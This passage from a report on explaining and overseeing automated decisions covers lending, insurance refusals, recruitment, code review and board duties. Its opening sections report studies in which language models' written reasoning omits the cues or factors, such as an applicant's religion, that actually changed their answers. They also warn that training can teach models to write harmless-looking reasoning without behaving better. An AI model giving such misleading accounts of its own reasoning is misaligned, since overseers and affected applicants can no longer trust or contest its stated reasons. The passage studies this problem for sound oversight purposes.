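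Young took the six types of cue from a 2025 study by Anthropic. Young reports that when a cue had changed a model's answer in that study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the cue only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the cue tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so a long memo shouldn't reassure a lender.

Newer models have done better on Young's version of the test, with rates from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Two of the most recent models, Qwen3.5-27B and MiniMax-M2.5, reached 68.3% and 73.1%. Larger models did not consistently do better. All 12 are open-weight models, which anyone can download, so the figures may not hold for the closed models that many institutions buy.

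These percentages vary from test to test, even for the same model. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in Anthropic's study and 74.8% in Young's, which used more explicit cues and a broader definition of acknowledgement. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, had measured 59% for the same model, against 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. Young's two ways of judging acknowledgement gave overall rates of 69.7% and 82.6% on the same answers. The tests all show that written reasoning sometimes omits what changed the answer, but a lender can't use them to determine how often its own system will do so.

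Young found that models acknowledged cues claiming they had given the same answer before only 35.5% of the time, the lowest rate for any type of cue. The lender could create a similar cue by accident if its software is given last year's refusal when the workshop applies again. Using a rough keyword count, Young also found signs of the cue in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. If the lender keeps the finished memo but deletes the reasoning, it may lose the only mention of what tipped the recommendation.

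Training can make matters worse, since models that developers reward for harmless-looking reasoning may learn to write it without behaving any better.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) raises a serious objection to the cue test. It argues that reasoning which omits a cue may be incomplete without being unfaithful. Its experiments sampled many chains of thought for each question and counted a success if any of them mentioned the cue. With 16 attempts, one small model came close to 90% when the cue was a professor's opinion, though the other two models stayed below 50%. Many accounts that look false may therefore be partial ones that happened to leave the cue out. This distinction matters to researchers who want to know how models work, but it helps the workshop's owner less, because she receives one letter and can't contest the factor that decided her case if the letter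 omits it.

### Loan decisions without planted answers

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning on ordinary test questions with no planted cues, though reasoning models did better than others. The cue tests may seem remote from lending, since banks don't usually give their software hints such as a Stanford professor's opinion. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) came closer to the workshop's case by having seven language models approve or reject 2,500 invented loan applications.

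The researchers created two versions of each application that differed in one respect, such as the applicant's religion or how formally she wrote. They then looked for factors that changed the approval rate but were cited in the written reasoning in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed. In one pair with identical finances, a sentence about religion changed the decision of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, but the reasoning did not cite religion as a reason in either version. It described the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern in one version and said her creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio in the other.

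A single pair proves little, because a language model can give different answers to the same input by chance. But across all the applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it mentioned religion in its reasoning in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed. Two Gemma models from Google approved formally written applications 3.3 and 4.4 points more often. These average differences are small, and since language models also wrote the variations, some pairs may have differed in unintended ways too. For that reason, Arcuschin and colleagues screened out 42% of the factors they had considered. They also point out that an unmentioned factor is not necessarily improper. But a lender that copied the paragraph about debt into a refusal letter could be giving a false reason, and no one could tell from the paragraph.

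Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, had models choose between pairs of invented drugs, policies or software products, each with four graded attributes, and name the attribute that mattered most. They also fitted a simple statistical formula to each model's earlier choices. The formula predicted 80.4% of new choices, so an outsider who had watched enough decisions could predict the next one fairly well without asking for a reason. But the attribute that a model named matched the one that counted most in the formula only 61% of the time. Some of the mismatches may be the formula's own errors, since it is only a reconstruction of how the model chose.

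Asking a language model what would have changed its answer does not work well either. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) found that models tend to propose changes so large that they would obviously change the answer. For the workshop, that might be twenty years of accounts, no debts and a request for £500. When researchers ask for the smallest change that would work, the models often propose one that doesn't change the answer.

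The lender would do better to make the change itself and run the application again. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, judge explanations by whether they help predict what a model does when its input changes. In one case, Gemma-3-27B was wrong in 26 of 30 attempts about the range of numbers a short program could return. The researchers suspected that the labels "max" and "min" in the program caused the mistake. After they renamed the labels "a" and "b", the mistake appeared once in 30 attempts. A full investigation of this kind cost about one or two dollars.

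Karvonen and colleagues also tested three tools that read a model's internal activity. An AI agent tried to predict the effect of changes to the input, and none of the tools improved its predictions. The tools had helped in earlier tests, where researchers had deliberately trained odd behaviour into a model, so they may still be useful for other purposes. A lender that wants to know whether the contract affected a recommendation would learn more from running the model thirty times with a renewed contract and thirty times without one than from any of these tools.

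### Models that people can read

Another possibility is to use a model simple enough that nobody needs a second tool to explain it. A scorecard for the workshop might look like this:

| Feature | Points | Workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Years of accounts | under 3: 10; 3 to 5: 20; over 5: 30 | 10 |
| Overdraft breaches | none: 30; one: 20; two or more: 5 | 5 |
| Loan as a share of annual sales | up to 10%: 20; up to 20%: 10; more: 0 | 10 |
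| Bills paid on time | 95% or more: 20; less: 10 | 20 |
| Total (60 needed to pass) | | 45 |

The owner can add this up herself. She can also see that if the bank withdraws the breach it recorded by mistake, she gains 15 points and passes. The table is the model, so the explanation doesn't depend on a choice of baseline or a method that someone could dispute.

A readable model can still be a bad one. Babic and colleagues imagine a formula for allocating donor organs that is simple and fair except that it cuts a patient's chances by a tenth for driving a red sports car. Anyone who reads that formula will rightly trust it less. The same rule could go unnoticed for years in a model that nobody can read.

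People disagree about how much accuracy an institution loses by using a readable model. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues, as Barez and colleagues report, that institutions should use readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards. Douglas accepts that complex models tend to be more accurate, and so sees a trade-off between explanation and performance. Babic and colleagues favour readable models where developers can build them, but warn that an equally accurate simple model can be very hard to find and may not exist, particularly for text and images. Barez and colleagues describe experimental language models whose internal workings are easier to trace, but these would have to be far larger than ordinary models to perform as well, which is impractical for now.

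None of this settles the question for a lender that works from a dozen figures per firm. The lender can measure how much accuracy it would lose by using a scorecard instead of a complex model if it builds both from its older loans and compares their predictions for more recent ones. The comparison will be incomplete, because it covers only firms that got a loan, and nobody knows whether the rejected ones would have repaid. But if the complex model identifies only a few more bad loans in a thousand, the lender can ask whether that improvement justifies refusing applicants for reasons it can't read. If the gap is large, the applicants whom the scorecard would wrongly refuse have a strong argument for the complex model.

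### Adopting or rejecting the software's reasons

The lender can use a model's explanation as evidence about the output, but has to check it as it would a junior analyst's report. If the attribution table points to the overdraft breaches, the officer knows which statements to open. If a rerun shows that religion or writing style changes the recommendation, the lender has found a problem to fix.

If the short trading history did lower the workshop's score, the lender then has to decide whether it accepts that as a reason. It may be willing to defend it, perhaps because its records show that firms with under three years of accounts default more often. It can then adopt the trading history as its own reason, tell the owner so, and answer her if she objects that she ran another joinery for ten years. If it would be ashamed to defend using the trading history, it should reassess her application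 without it. It can't leave the trading history in the model and put a more presentable reason in the letter, because the trading history would still have led to the refusal.

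## What records from deployed systems show

Institutions keep records about their own systems for everyday reasons, such as tracking staff output and answering complaints. Regulators, reporters and researchers have obtained some of these records, which cover far more cases than any experiment and involve staff with jobs to protect. But nobody planted errors in these cases, so the records rarely show which outputs were wrong.

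### Hiring managers and low scores

Many British employers use software that analyses applicants' written answers and skills tests and scores each applicant for "fit". The recruiter decides how much weight to give each trait, such as adaptability or resourcefulness. Most employers who spoke to the UK regulator considered these tools decision support, because a hiring manager had to review the scores on a dashboard and choose by hand who went through to the next stage.

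According to the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, part of its 2026 report on recruitment, the evidence indicated that employers were in practice using recruitment tools to make solely automated decisions. Employers could not consistently show how they stopped managers from relying too heavily on the scores when many people applied. The ICO often saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring applicants.

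In the ICO's case study, a tool marks each applicant red, amber or green and also shows the manager the applicant's answers. She has been trained to review every score. She starts with the greens, may look at some ambers, and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO treats these rejections as solely automated, even though the manager clicks the button.

So the same manager, working under the same instructions, decided some cases and merely approved others. She weighed green applicants' answers against their scores, but would have rejected anyone the tool marked red, whatever he had written. The employer could easily miss this in its figures, because if she turns down half of the greens and never overrules a red, she still disagrees with the tool often enough to look independent. To see the difference, the employer would have to count her disagreements separately for each colour.

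The ICO does not report how many applications went unread, so its findings show that this happens but not how often. It also cites a survey of 1,000 British HR and talent professionals by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% reported automating rejections entirely. That figure leaves out managers like the one in the case study, who would probably say they review everybody.

### Nursing-home stays and a 1% target

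Medicare Advantage is a taxpayer-funded alternative to traditional Medicare, the US public health insurance for older and disabled people. The private insurers that run it decide how long to pay for a patient's nursing home care after a hospital stay. Many use NaviHealth, a company that UnitedHealth bought in 2020. Its software, nH Predict, compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with a database of 6 million patients, then predicts the length of stay and a discharge date. Staff are supposed to end payment only when the patient no longer meets Medicare's coverage rules.

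In 2023 Casey Ross and Bob Herman of STAT, a health news site, investigated how insurers used these predictions. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page reproduces their articles. The software predicted that Frances Walter, an 85-year-old patient with a shattered shoulder, could leave after 16.6 days, and her insurer stopped paying on the 17th. Her medical notes recorded that she could not dress herself, go to the bathroom or push a walker without help. Two days before the refusal, a NaviHealth medical director had cited the 16.6 days in asserting that she had recovered enough. More than a year later, a judge called the insurer's conclusion "at best, speculative" and found that the insurer owed her for more than three weeks of treatment.

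Dolores Millam had a broken leg, and her doctor told her to keep her weight off it for at least six weeks. The software predicted a stay of 15 days. UnitedHealthcare stopped paying a couple of days after the predicted date, when staff were still moving her with a hoist. She lost her first two appeals, and her bill reached almost $40,000 before a judge ordered the insurer to pay in full.

A refusal close to the predicted date proves little by itself, because a good forecast should often fall near the date a careful reviewer would choose. These two cases are more troubling because the patients' notes contradicted the forecast. But they came to light because the families challenged the refusals, so they can't show how staff handled the patients who went home on time.

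STAT later obtained evidence of how managers wanted staff to treat the forecasts. According to STAT's entry for the Online Journalism Awards, NaviHealth set an overall target of keeping stays within 1% of the days the software projected, and employees who did not comply faced dismissal. For a projected stay of 15 days, 1% is less than four hours. If the target applied to the total across many patients, an employee could still give one patient three extra days, but would have to shorten other patients' stays to compensate.

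A target like this is useful evidence because managers set it before they know anything about the patient. Under Medicare's rules, the employee must decide whether the patient still needs care, but an employee with a 1% target also has to consider how that decision will affect the average. The target does not show what employees did. Some may have missed it every month, and a company can meet it honestly if its forecasts are accurate. Finding out would require comparing refusals with patients' notes, both before and after managers introduced the target.

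NaviHealth told STAT that it based coverage decisions on Medicare's criteria and the patient's plan, not on the tool, and described the forecast as a guide for families and carers. Blumenthal (2025), in *Letter from Ranking Member Blumenthal to UHC*, recalls that insurers investigated by a US Senate subcommittee similarly denied that such technologies had final authority over refusals. That denial could be true even if the staff who had final authority followed the forecast every time.

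The families of two deceased patients sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota in 2023, alleging that the tool overrode physicians' decisions. In March 2026 a magistrate judge granted at least part of the families' request for company documents in six of seven categories, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. The order covers internal records on whether UnitedHealth designed the technology to override doctors' judgement, according to Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*. Under the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026), UnitedHealth could amend its defence in September, and the families have until 14 October to name their experts. The amendment concerns damages, not how staff used the forecasts, according to the *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants'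 Motion* (2026). The court has not yet decided whether the families' account is right.

### 1.2 seconds per claim

The insurer Cigna uses a much simpler system called PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis. It lists the tests and treatments that Cigna accepts for particular illnesses. If a doctor bills for a test that is not listed for the patient's diagnosis, the system flags the claim for refusal. Many US states require a doctor employed by the insurer to review a claim before the insurer refuses it on medical grounds. Regulators expect that doctor to examine the patient's records, consult the coverage policy and use medical expertise.

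In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on internal Cigna documents and interviews with former staff. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims through its PxDx system, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor refused 121,000 claims in that period. Cigna sent its doctors monthly scorecards showing how many cases they had handled. A former Cigna doctor described selecting claims in batches and clicking to submit them, which took ten seconds for 50 claims.

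At an average of 1.2 seconds per refusal, the doctors could have reviewed very few claims carefully, even if they rushed the rest. The 300,000 refusals would have taken 100 hours in total. If the doctors had used all of that time for five-minute reviews, they could have reviewed 1,200 claims, or 0.4% of the total, with no time left for the others.

Timing data can therefore show that a review did not happen, if the clock covers all the relevant work. It is much less reliable for showing that a review did happen, because a loan officer may open the workshop's file, go for lunch and confirm the refusal an hour later. The time an honest review needs also depends on the task. Someone could check in two seconds that a billing code does not match a list, but could not decide in that time whether a patient needed a blood test.

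Cigna told ProPublica that the description of doctors rejecting claims without examining them was "incorrect" and that the reporting was biased and incomplete, but it did not answer detailed questions about the numbers. According to *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* (Hilton, 2025), Cigna also argues that PxDx speeds up payment for common, low-cost tests, that reviews happen only after treatment, and that most patients pay nothing extra even after a refusal. It maintains that PxDx "is not powered by AI or an algorithm".

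A lookup table can leave a reviewer with as little to do as a neural network can, so that last argument matters less than it seems. A lookup table is also easier to explain, which makes Cigna's case unusual. A Cigna medical officer told the court that every patient refused through PxDx receives a separate letter listing the services, the diagnosis codes and the coverage policy that Cigna applied. If those letters are accurate, Cigna can give the actual reason for each refusal, which is that the test did not match the diagnosis on the list. But it may be unable to defend the claim that a doctor decided the test was unnecessary.

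The plaintiffs' health plans promised that a medical director would decide medical necessity. Cigna argued that its process met this requirement because medical directors approved the refusals. In *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, Judge Drozd interpreted the plan and rejected the argument that an algorithm may decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". Because he was testing whether the plaintiffs had a case, he assumed that their allegations were true, including the 1.2 seconds, and did not find that Cigna's doctors had actually worked that way.

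The same ruling shows how hard it is for patients to know what happened to their claims. Three plaintiffs said PxDx had denied their claims. Cigna's medical officer stated that no PxDx letters existed for those claims. The plaintiffs had no evidence to the contrary, so the judge held that they could not sue over the use of PxDx. Another plaintiff, Randall Rentsch, had received a letter that mentioned PxDx, but said he understood what it meant only after reading ProPublica's article.

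Cigna (2025) denied the remaining allegations in its answer to the court. By August 2026 it had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The two sides proposed to finish questioning Cigna's last corporate representative by 15 October. The plaintiffs would then ask the judge by 29 October to let them also represent other patients. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

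### Appeals and reversals

Nick van Terheyden, one of the patients in ProPublica's report, is a doctor. Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test that had confirmed he had a vitamin D deficiency. He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, which would have been hard to document without a test. He then went to an outside reviewer, who decided seven months after the test that it had been justified, and Cigna paid.

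The second refusal had a reason specific to his case, so somebody had probably looked at his records by then, but the reason was bad. The original refusal would be listed as correct in a count of internal appeals and as wrong in a count of external ones. Millam's case also changed on the third attempt. A reversal rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the insurer says which stage it covers.

Most people never appeal an insurer's refusal. Federal data cited by OPB, a US public broadcaster, show that insurers issued more than 49 million refusals in 2021 and that customers appealed about 0.2% of them. Cigna expected only 5% of patients refused through PxDx to appeal. In Medicare Advantage, Ross and Herman found nearly 150,000 appeals in 2022, 58% more than in 2020, and federal records show that most refusals of skilled nursing care are eventually overturned. But the database omits some appeals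 and everyone who gave up.

Suppose an insurer refuses 1,000 claims, 50 patients appeal and 40 of them win. Even if every appeal was decided correctly, anywhere from 40 to 990 of the refusals could have been wrong, because nobody checked the other 950. Critics may still say that 80% of the refusals were wrong, and the insurer may say that 96% stood. People with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, which would make 80% too high an estimate for all refusals. But very ill patients may have good cases and lack the strength to pursue them. Millam's daughter made about 100 phone calls and found a free legal service.

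Reversals also don't show directly whether the original reviewer did any work. A careful loan officer could refuse the joinery workshop on Tuesday and lose an appeal on Friday because the owner has since obtained the signed renewal. But if the renewal was already in the file on Tuesday, the officer missed or ignored it. An institution that records which document changed the outcome, and when it received that document, can learn much more from a few appeals than from a high reversal rate.

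### Polish clerks and the unemployed

In 2014 Poland's job centres began sorting unemployed people into three profiles that determined what help they could receive. Software calculated each profile from personal details and from answers that a clerk entered during an interview. The clerk could then change the result. Panoptykon, a Polish digital-rights foundation, reported that clerks did so in fewer than one case in a hundred.

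A rate that low is consistent with clerks having stopped thinking about the result. Panoptykon pointed to lack of time, fear of repercussions from supervisors and a belief that the computer was objective. But the clerks could also have checked every profile and agreed, like the officer Anna with her perfect model. Clerks also entered the answers, so they could influence the profile before the software calculated it. If a clerk interpreted a hesitant answer generously to get someone onto a training course, the software would produce the profile she wanted and the statistics would record no override.

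The override rate therefore gave the ministry good reason to investigate, but it didn't measure how many people got the wrong profile. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal didn't have to determine that number. It ruled against the scheme in 2018 because the rules on what personal data the scheme used should have been in an Act of Parliament, and the government then abandoned it.

### More code than people can review

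Programmers propose changes to shared software in pull requests, which a colleague normally reviews before the changes become part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set engineers a goal of using AI to double their output of pull requests within a year.

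They roughly reached the goal in the tenth month, when about 90% of pull requests carried a label marking them as AI-written. The total number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its level in early 2025, but the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times. The share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that included a reviewer's written comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Applying these rounded shares to the growth in volume gives a rough picture of what happened to every 100 pull requests that the company used to handle:

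| | Before | By the end of the study |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed it and commented | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved it without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

People therefore commented on more pull requests than before, even though the share with human comments fell. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Software reviewed much of the rest, as the share of pull requests that received an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

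A reviewer who approves code without comment may have read it closely and found nothing to add. Other findings also cast some doubt on the idea that people were approving AI-written code without scrutiny. After the goal was in place, AI-written pull requests received about 9% more human comments than others by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. They also took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to acceptance, and were no less likely to have a human reviewer. The decline affected the company's review process as a whole.

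It is also unclear whether the decline did any damage. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, and authors were no more likely to follow AI-written work with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that their measures miss some defects, outages and code that will be hard to maintain. Someone who trusts the automated reviews could argue that the company saved its engineers a lot of unnecessary reading. In that case, the company should state which changes it accepts without a person's review, and stop counting a silent approval as proof that someone understood the code.

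### Does volume make review nominal?

These figures suggest the general hypothesis that review becomes a formality once there are more outputs than reviewers can examine. The code study supports this because the number of commented reviews per person stayed flat as the work increased. But the study covers only one company, and automated review spread as the volume rose. The number may have stayed flat because reviewers were overloaded, because they trusted the software, or both.

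Evidence from other programmers is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public AI projects from 224 organisations. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no detectable AI use. The rate for pull requests with traces of AI was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but weighting the results by contributor removed the difference. A few very prolific people can therefore make AI-written code look less reviewed than it is for most contributors. For a group the study calls "fleet operators", the rate dropped below 30%. It was already only about 50% in early 2024, before the study could detect any AI-written pull requests, so AI cannot explain the whole gap.

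*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed and interviewed developers, and suggests that rising review volume leads them to adopt AI for reviewing. It found no support for the idea that this removes the difficulty of keeping up. Of those who responded to AI comments on code they were reviewing, 89% checked whether the comments were valid. An organisation that counts AI comments as extra capacity should subtract the time people spend checking them.

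The recruitment cases fit the hypothesis, since employers had the most trouble showing real review when many people applied. If ProPublica's account is right, Cigna's case is different because the company designed a process in which its doctors would not have to open the files, so the lack of review didn't come from doctors gradually falling behind. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive who helped create PxDx, told ProPublica that small claims cost more to review than to pay, and that manual review of every refusal would have meant hiring many more doctors.

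Managers determine how many cases each reviewer handles when they set staffing and deadlines. Too many cases can make review nominal, and so can fear. Even with plenty of time, a NaviHealth employee could fear missing the 1% target, and a Polish clerk could fear her supervisor. None of these records shows a daily caseload at which people stop examining cases. A better test would give some teams more reviewers while keeping the software, targets and types of case the same, then measure whether those teams catch more errors.

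### Robodebt, a rule that anyone could explain

Australia's Robodebt scheme spread a claimant's annual income evenly over the year's fortnights, so it credited a seasonal fruit picker with wages in weeks when she had no work. If she couldn't produce old payslips to show otherwise, the government could demand money back.

The averaged income was an operative reason for each debt, because a different annual income would have produced a different debt, and an official could have stated that reason truthfully. But Australian law based benefits on what people earned in each fortnight, which an annual average does not show. In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt it had raised in this way against Deanna Amato, a former benefit recipient, was not valid. It later announced refunds of 721 million Australian dollars, and a royal commission concluded in 2023 that the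 scheme was neither fair nor legal.

Adding an official to check the calculation would not have helped. He could have confirmed that the fruit picker's 13,000 dollars averaged 500 dollars a fortnight, signed the debt notice and explained it accurately. To protect her, he would have needed her payslips and the authority to reject the average.

Still, because the rule could be stated, lawyers could compare it directly with the law. Someone refused by an unexplained score would first have to discover what the score depended on. The explanation made clear what the government had to justify, but Robodebt was unlawful because the government could not justify the rule.

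## What a board can ask and what it must be able to show

The lender's directors will never open the workshop's file. They make a few large decisions each year, such as whether to buy the scoring software, while officers and the software handle thousands of applications. The law firm Goodwin (2026) describes two duties. The duty of care requires directors to be reasonably informed when they decide something. The duty of oversight requires them to maintain a reporting system that brings serious risks to their attention. Under Delaware's Caremark doctrine, which Fenwick's *AI in the Boardroom* applies to AI, directors may be personally liable for a sustained failure of oversight.

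A board should therefore be able to give the reasons that actually determined its own decisions. It also needs evidence that someone at the lender can do the same for every refused loan, though the board itself can't and doesn't need to.

### Star's directors and their board papers

The Australian case *ASIC v Bekier* (2026) involved both duties. Star Entertainment runs casinos. Its largest "junket", an operator that brings in wealthy gamblers, was Suncity, which the press had linked to crime. Star also let customers gamble with money from China UnionPay cards, which UnionPay prohibited, and misled its own bank about this. In December 2022 the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), the corporate regulator, sued 11 of Star's current and former directors and executives for lack of care and diligence.

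Some of the directors argued that nobody could have absorbed all the papers they received, according to Fasken's *AI in the boardroom* (2026). Justice Michael Lee agreed that board papers had become absurd. AICD's *AI and board reporting* recounts his remark that a once modest bundle now resembled "an electronic publishing project", with summaries on top of summaries. Mondaq's *Star decision key learnings for the employment and safety context* mentions packs of 300 to 700 pages. But Lee did not accept volume as an excuse, because a board can control what it receives.

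This argument led Lee to discuss AI. In *Corporate responsibility and directors' duties in the era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Bell, the Chief Justice of New South Wales, calls the judgment the first in Australia to reflect on directors' use of AI. Bell quotes Lee's view that it would be "jejune to deny" that many directors informally use AI to prepare for meetings. Lee saw "nothing objectionable" in tools that help with board materials, according to the Institute of Directors' *AI in the boardroom* (2026). He wanted boards to adopt formal policies on such tools instead of quietly tolerating "shadow" use, and he left ethical reasoning and judgement to the directors.

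If nine directors each ask a different chatbot to summarise 500 pages of board papers, they may arrive at the meeting having read nine different accounts, and none of them knows what the others' summaries left out. A director who reads only the summary can't notice that a warning is missing. If the board instead asks management to cut the 500 pages to twenty, every director at least reads the same twenty, and a named manager is responsible for what she left out.

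These remarks did not decide who was liable. The court found that the former chief executive, Matthias Bekier, and the former general counsel, Paula Martin, had breached their duties, and it dismissed the claims against all seven non-executive directors, according to ASIC's *Federal Court finds two Star Entertainment senior executives breached duties* (2026). Among other failures, Bekier had not dealt properly with a KPMG report on weaknesses in Star's money-laundering controls. Martin had not properly informed the board about the risks of dealing with Suncity. Hanrahan's *ASIC and The Star* (2026) reports that ASIC proved four of its seven claims against Bekier and all three against Martin.

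The court later fined Bekier 700,000 Australian dollars and Martin 400,000, and banned them from managing companies for six and seven years respectively. Both filed appeals in July, according to ASIC's *Former Star Entertainment executives Mathias Bekier and Paula Martin disqualified* (2026). ASIC has decided not to appeal the result for the non-executives.

Australasian Lawyer's *ASIC faults Star Entertainment directors over junket and UnionPay failures* (2026) makes this outcome less clear by opening with the statement that "directors and officers" had breached core duties. Bekier was managing director as well as chief executive, so one director did lose, but a reader could easily conclude that the court had condemned the board for not reading its papers.

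The non-executives benefited from the familiar rule that directors may rely on what management tells them without verifying it, unless they know, or with ordinary care should have known, facts that make this unsafe. The judgment's official summary, which Dundas Lawyers' *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Bekier (Liability Judgment) [2026] FCA 196* (2026) reproduces, adds that it is irrelevant what a reasonable officer would have done with information the real officer never had. Lee still criticised the non-executives. William Buck's *A landmark Federal Court judgement raises the bar for board reporting* quotes him as saying that the evidence did not present "a portrait of directors actively pressing management with difficult questions".

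Suppose the lender's managers report to the board every quarter that an officer reviews each refusal. Under the rule in *Bekier*, the directors may rely on that. But if the same report shows that officers confirm 99.8% of recommended refusals in an average of 40 seconds each, the directors should ask what the review consists of.

### Relying on people who rely on machines

Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated, lets directors rely on information from officers, employees, board committees and outside experts if they reasonably believe those sources are reliable and competent. An article published by Mondaq argues that software doesn't belong on that list, because it can't exercise professional judgement or take legal responsibility. The board therefore has to rely on the people who use the software and validate its results.

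Bell reaches a similar view from the Australian statute, which presumes that a director's reliance on an employee, a professional adviser, a fellow director or a committee was reasonable if the director acted in good faith and assessed the advice independently. Directors can also delegate their powers to a committee or to any other "person", but the law does not count software as a person.

A company could satisfy the wording of these rules and miss their purpose. The lender's credit director might ask a language model whether to expand into a new region, put her name on its answer and send it to the board. The directors would be relying on a competent officer who had checked nothing. Bell asks whether a delegate who simply uses AI to do a job has in substance delegated the job to AI, which the statute does not allow. He also suggests that directors may need grounds to believe an adviser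 is competent in using AI as well as in her own field. As a sitting judge, he leaves most such questions for an actual case.

The board can ask the credit director which figures she traced to their source, and she can name them only if she traced some. This is a reason to go through a person even if people are no more accurate than software. Bell proposes that boards require management to disclose whether it used AI in a paper, how it obtained and verified the material, and whether it considers the material reliable. If the credit director has to write "I did not verify the forecast", the board learns something it could not have learned from her name alone.

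Courts also protect directors whose honest business decisions turn out badly. In Australia, the director must have rationally believed that the decision was in the company's best interests. One judge has said that this belief needs some arguable reasoning behind it, even if the reasoning is unconvincing. Bell thinks it extremely doubtful that a director who simply adopts a bot's recommendation could meet even this low standard, because the reasoning has to be the director's own.

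Some academics worry that boards will use AI too little. Bell cites O'Malley, who expects courts to ask whether directors used every AI tool that could have improved their information. *The Artificially Intelligent Boardroom*, a 2025 Stanford paper, argues that AI can make boards less dependent on management for information. This would matter at a company like Star, whose executives kept serious problems from the board. However, a search tool can only find what people have written down and given it access to. Bell considers a duty to consult everything too prescriptive and would have directors ask whether they have enough reliable information to decide.

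*Fortis Advisors v. Krafton*, a 2026 Delaware case, shows what can happen when an executive's stated reasons differ from the ones he acts on. Krafton, a South Korean video-game publisher, had bought the studio that makes *Subnautica* and would owe up to $250 million more if the studio did well enough. As Bell tells it, Krafton's chief executive decided the deal was a bad one. His lawyers warned him that firing the studio's key employees would not eliminate the payment, so he consulted ChatGPT and followed almost all of its recommendations.

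The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *How a Buyer’s AI Conversations Sank Its Earnout Avoidance Strategy* (2026) reports that the dismissal letters gave one reason, that the employees intended to release *Subnautica 2* too early. The court found that neither this nor any of Krafton's other justifications was a valid cause. Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Enters the Chat Following CEO’s Bot Debacle* (2026) reports that the court treated the chatbot session as evidence that the stated cause was a pretext. The chief executive had deleted the logs, but the exchanges still became evidence at trial.

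The case was about a contract, not directors' duties, and the chief executive did have reasons of his own. But a board that approved those dismissals based on the letters would have approved a reason that played no part in the decision to dismiss.

### Four questions for management

For the decisions made below it, the board first needs to know which of them involve machine outputs. The article published by Mondaq recommends regular reports that identify important uses of AI and classify them by risk and by how critical the decisions are. The directors can then put four questions to management about any use on the list. For the lender's refusals, the answers might sound like this:

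| The board asks | A bad answer | A good answer |
|---|---|---|
| Can the person responsible for this refusal explain it without the system's text? | "The application scored 0.31 and showed elevated risk." | "Her main customer's contract runs out in three months. Without it, her spare cash covers half the repayments." |
| What would have changed the decision? | "A stronger application." | "A signed renewal, or a request for £15,000." |
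| Where did you last depart from the output, and why? | "Officers can override the system at any time." | "Last Thursday, for a bakery. The software had counted a loan the owner repaid in May. We lent, and we reported the fault to the supplier." |
| What share of wrong outputs do reviewers catch? | "They approve 97% of outputs, so the system is accurate." | "They caught 41 of the 60 errors we planted this year. They missed most of the ones involving out-of-date accounts." |

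The company secretary should draw the case to be explained at random from the full list of refusals, because managers would naturally bring their best file. The officer may consult the bank statements and any notes he dated at the time, but not the software's memo, since anyone holding the memo can paraphrase it. He may admit that the score decided the case and that he looked no further. That answer is more useful to the board than a polished story, and the directors should then ask whoever chose the model and the threshold to defend those choices. If a rule decided the case, such as the automatic refusal of bankrupt applicants, they should ask the manager responsible for the rule.

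A board can't learn much from one file. If the lender can't explain one refusal in ten, a random sample of five refusals has a 41% chance of including at least one it can't explain, and a sample of twenty has an 88% chance. A board that asks about five randomly chosen refusals every quarter would therefore probably find the problem within a year.

The directors can ask what would have changed the decision. The answer is also a claim about other cases, so they can check it. If the officer says that a signed renewal would have outweighed a score of 0.31, they can ask what happened to firms with equally low scores and secure contracts. If the lender refused all of them, the renewal probably wouldn't have helped the workshop either. The officer may still be sincere, since people can give detailed reasons for choices they never made. If no similar case exists, an auditor can construct one.

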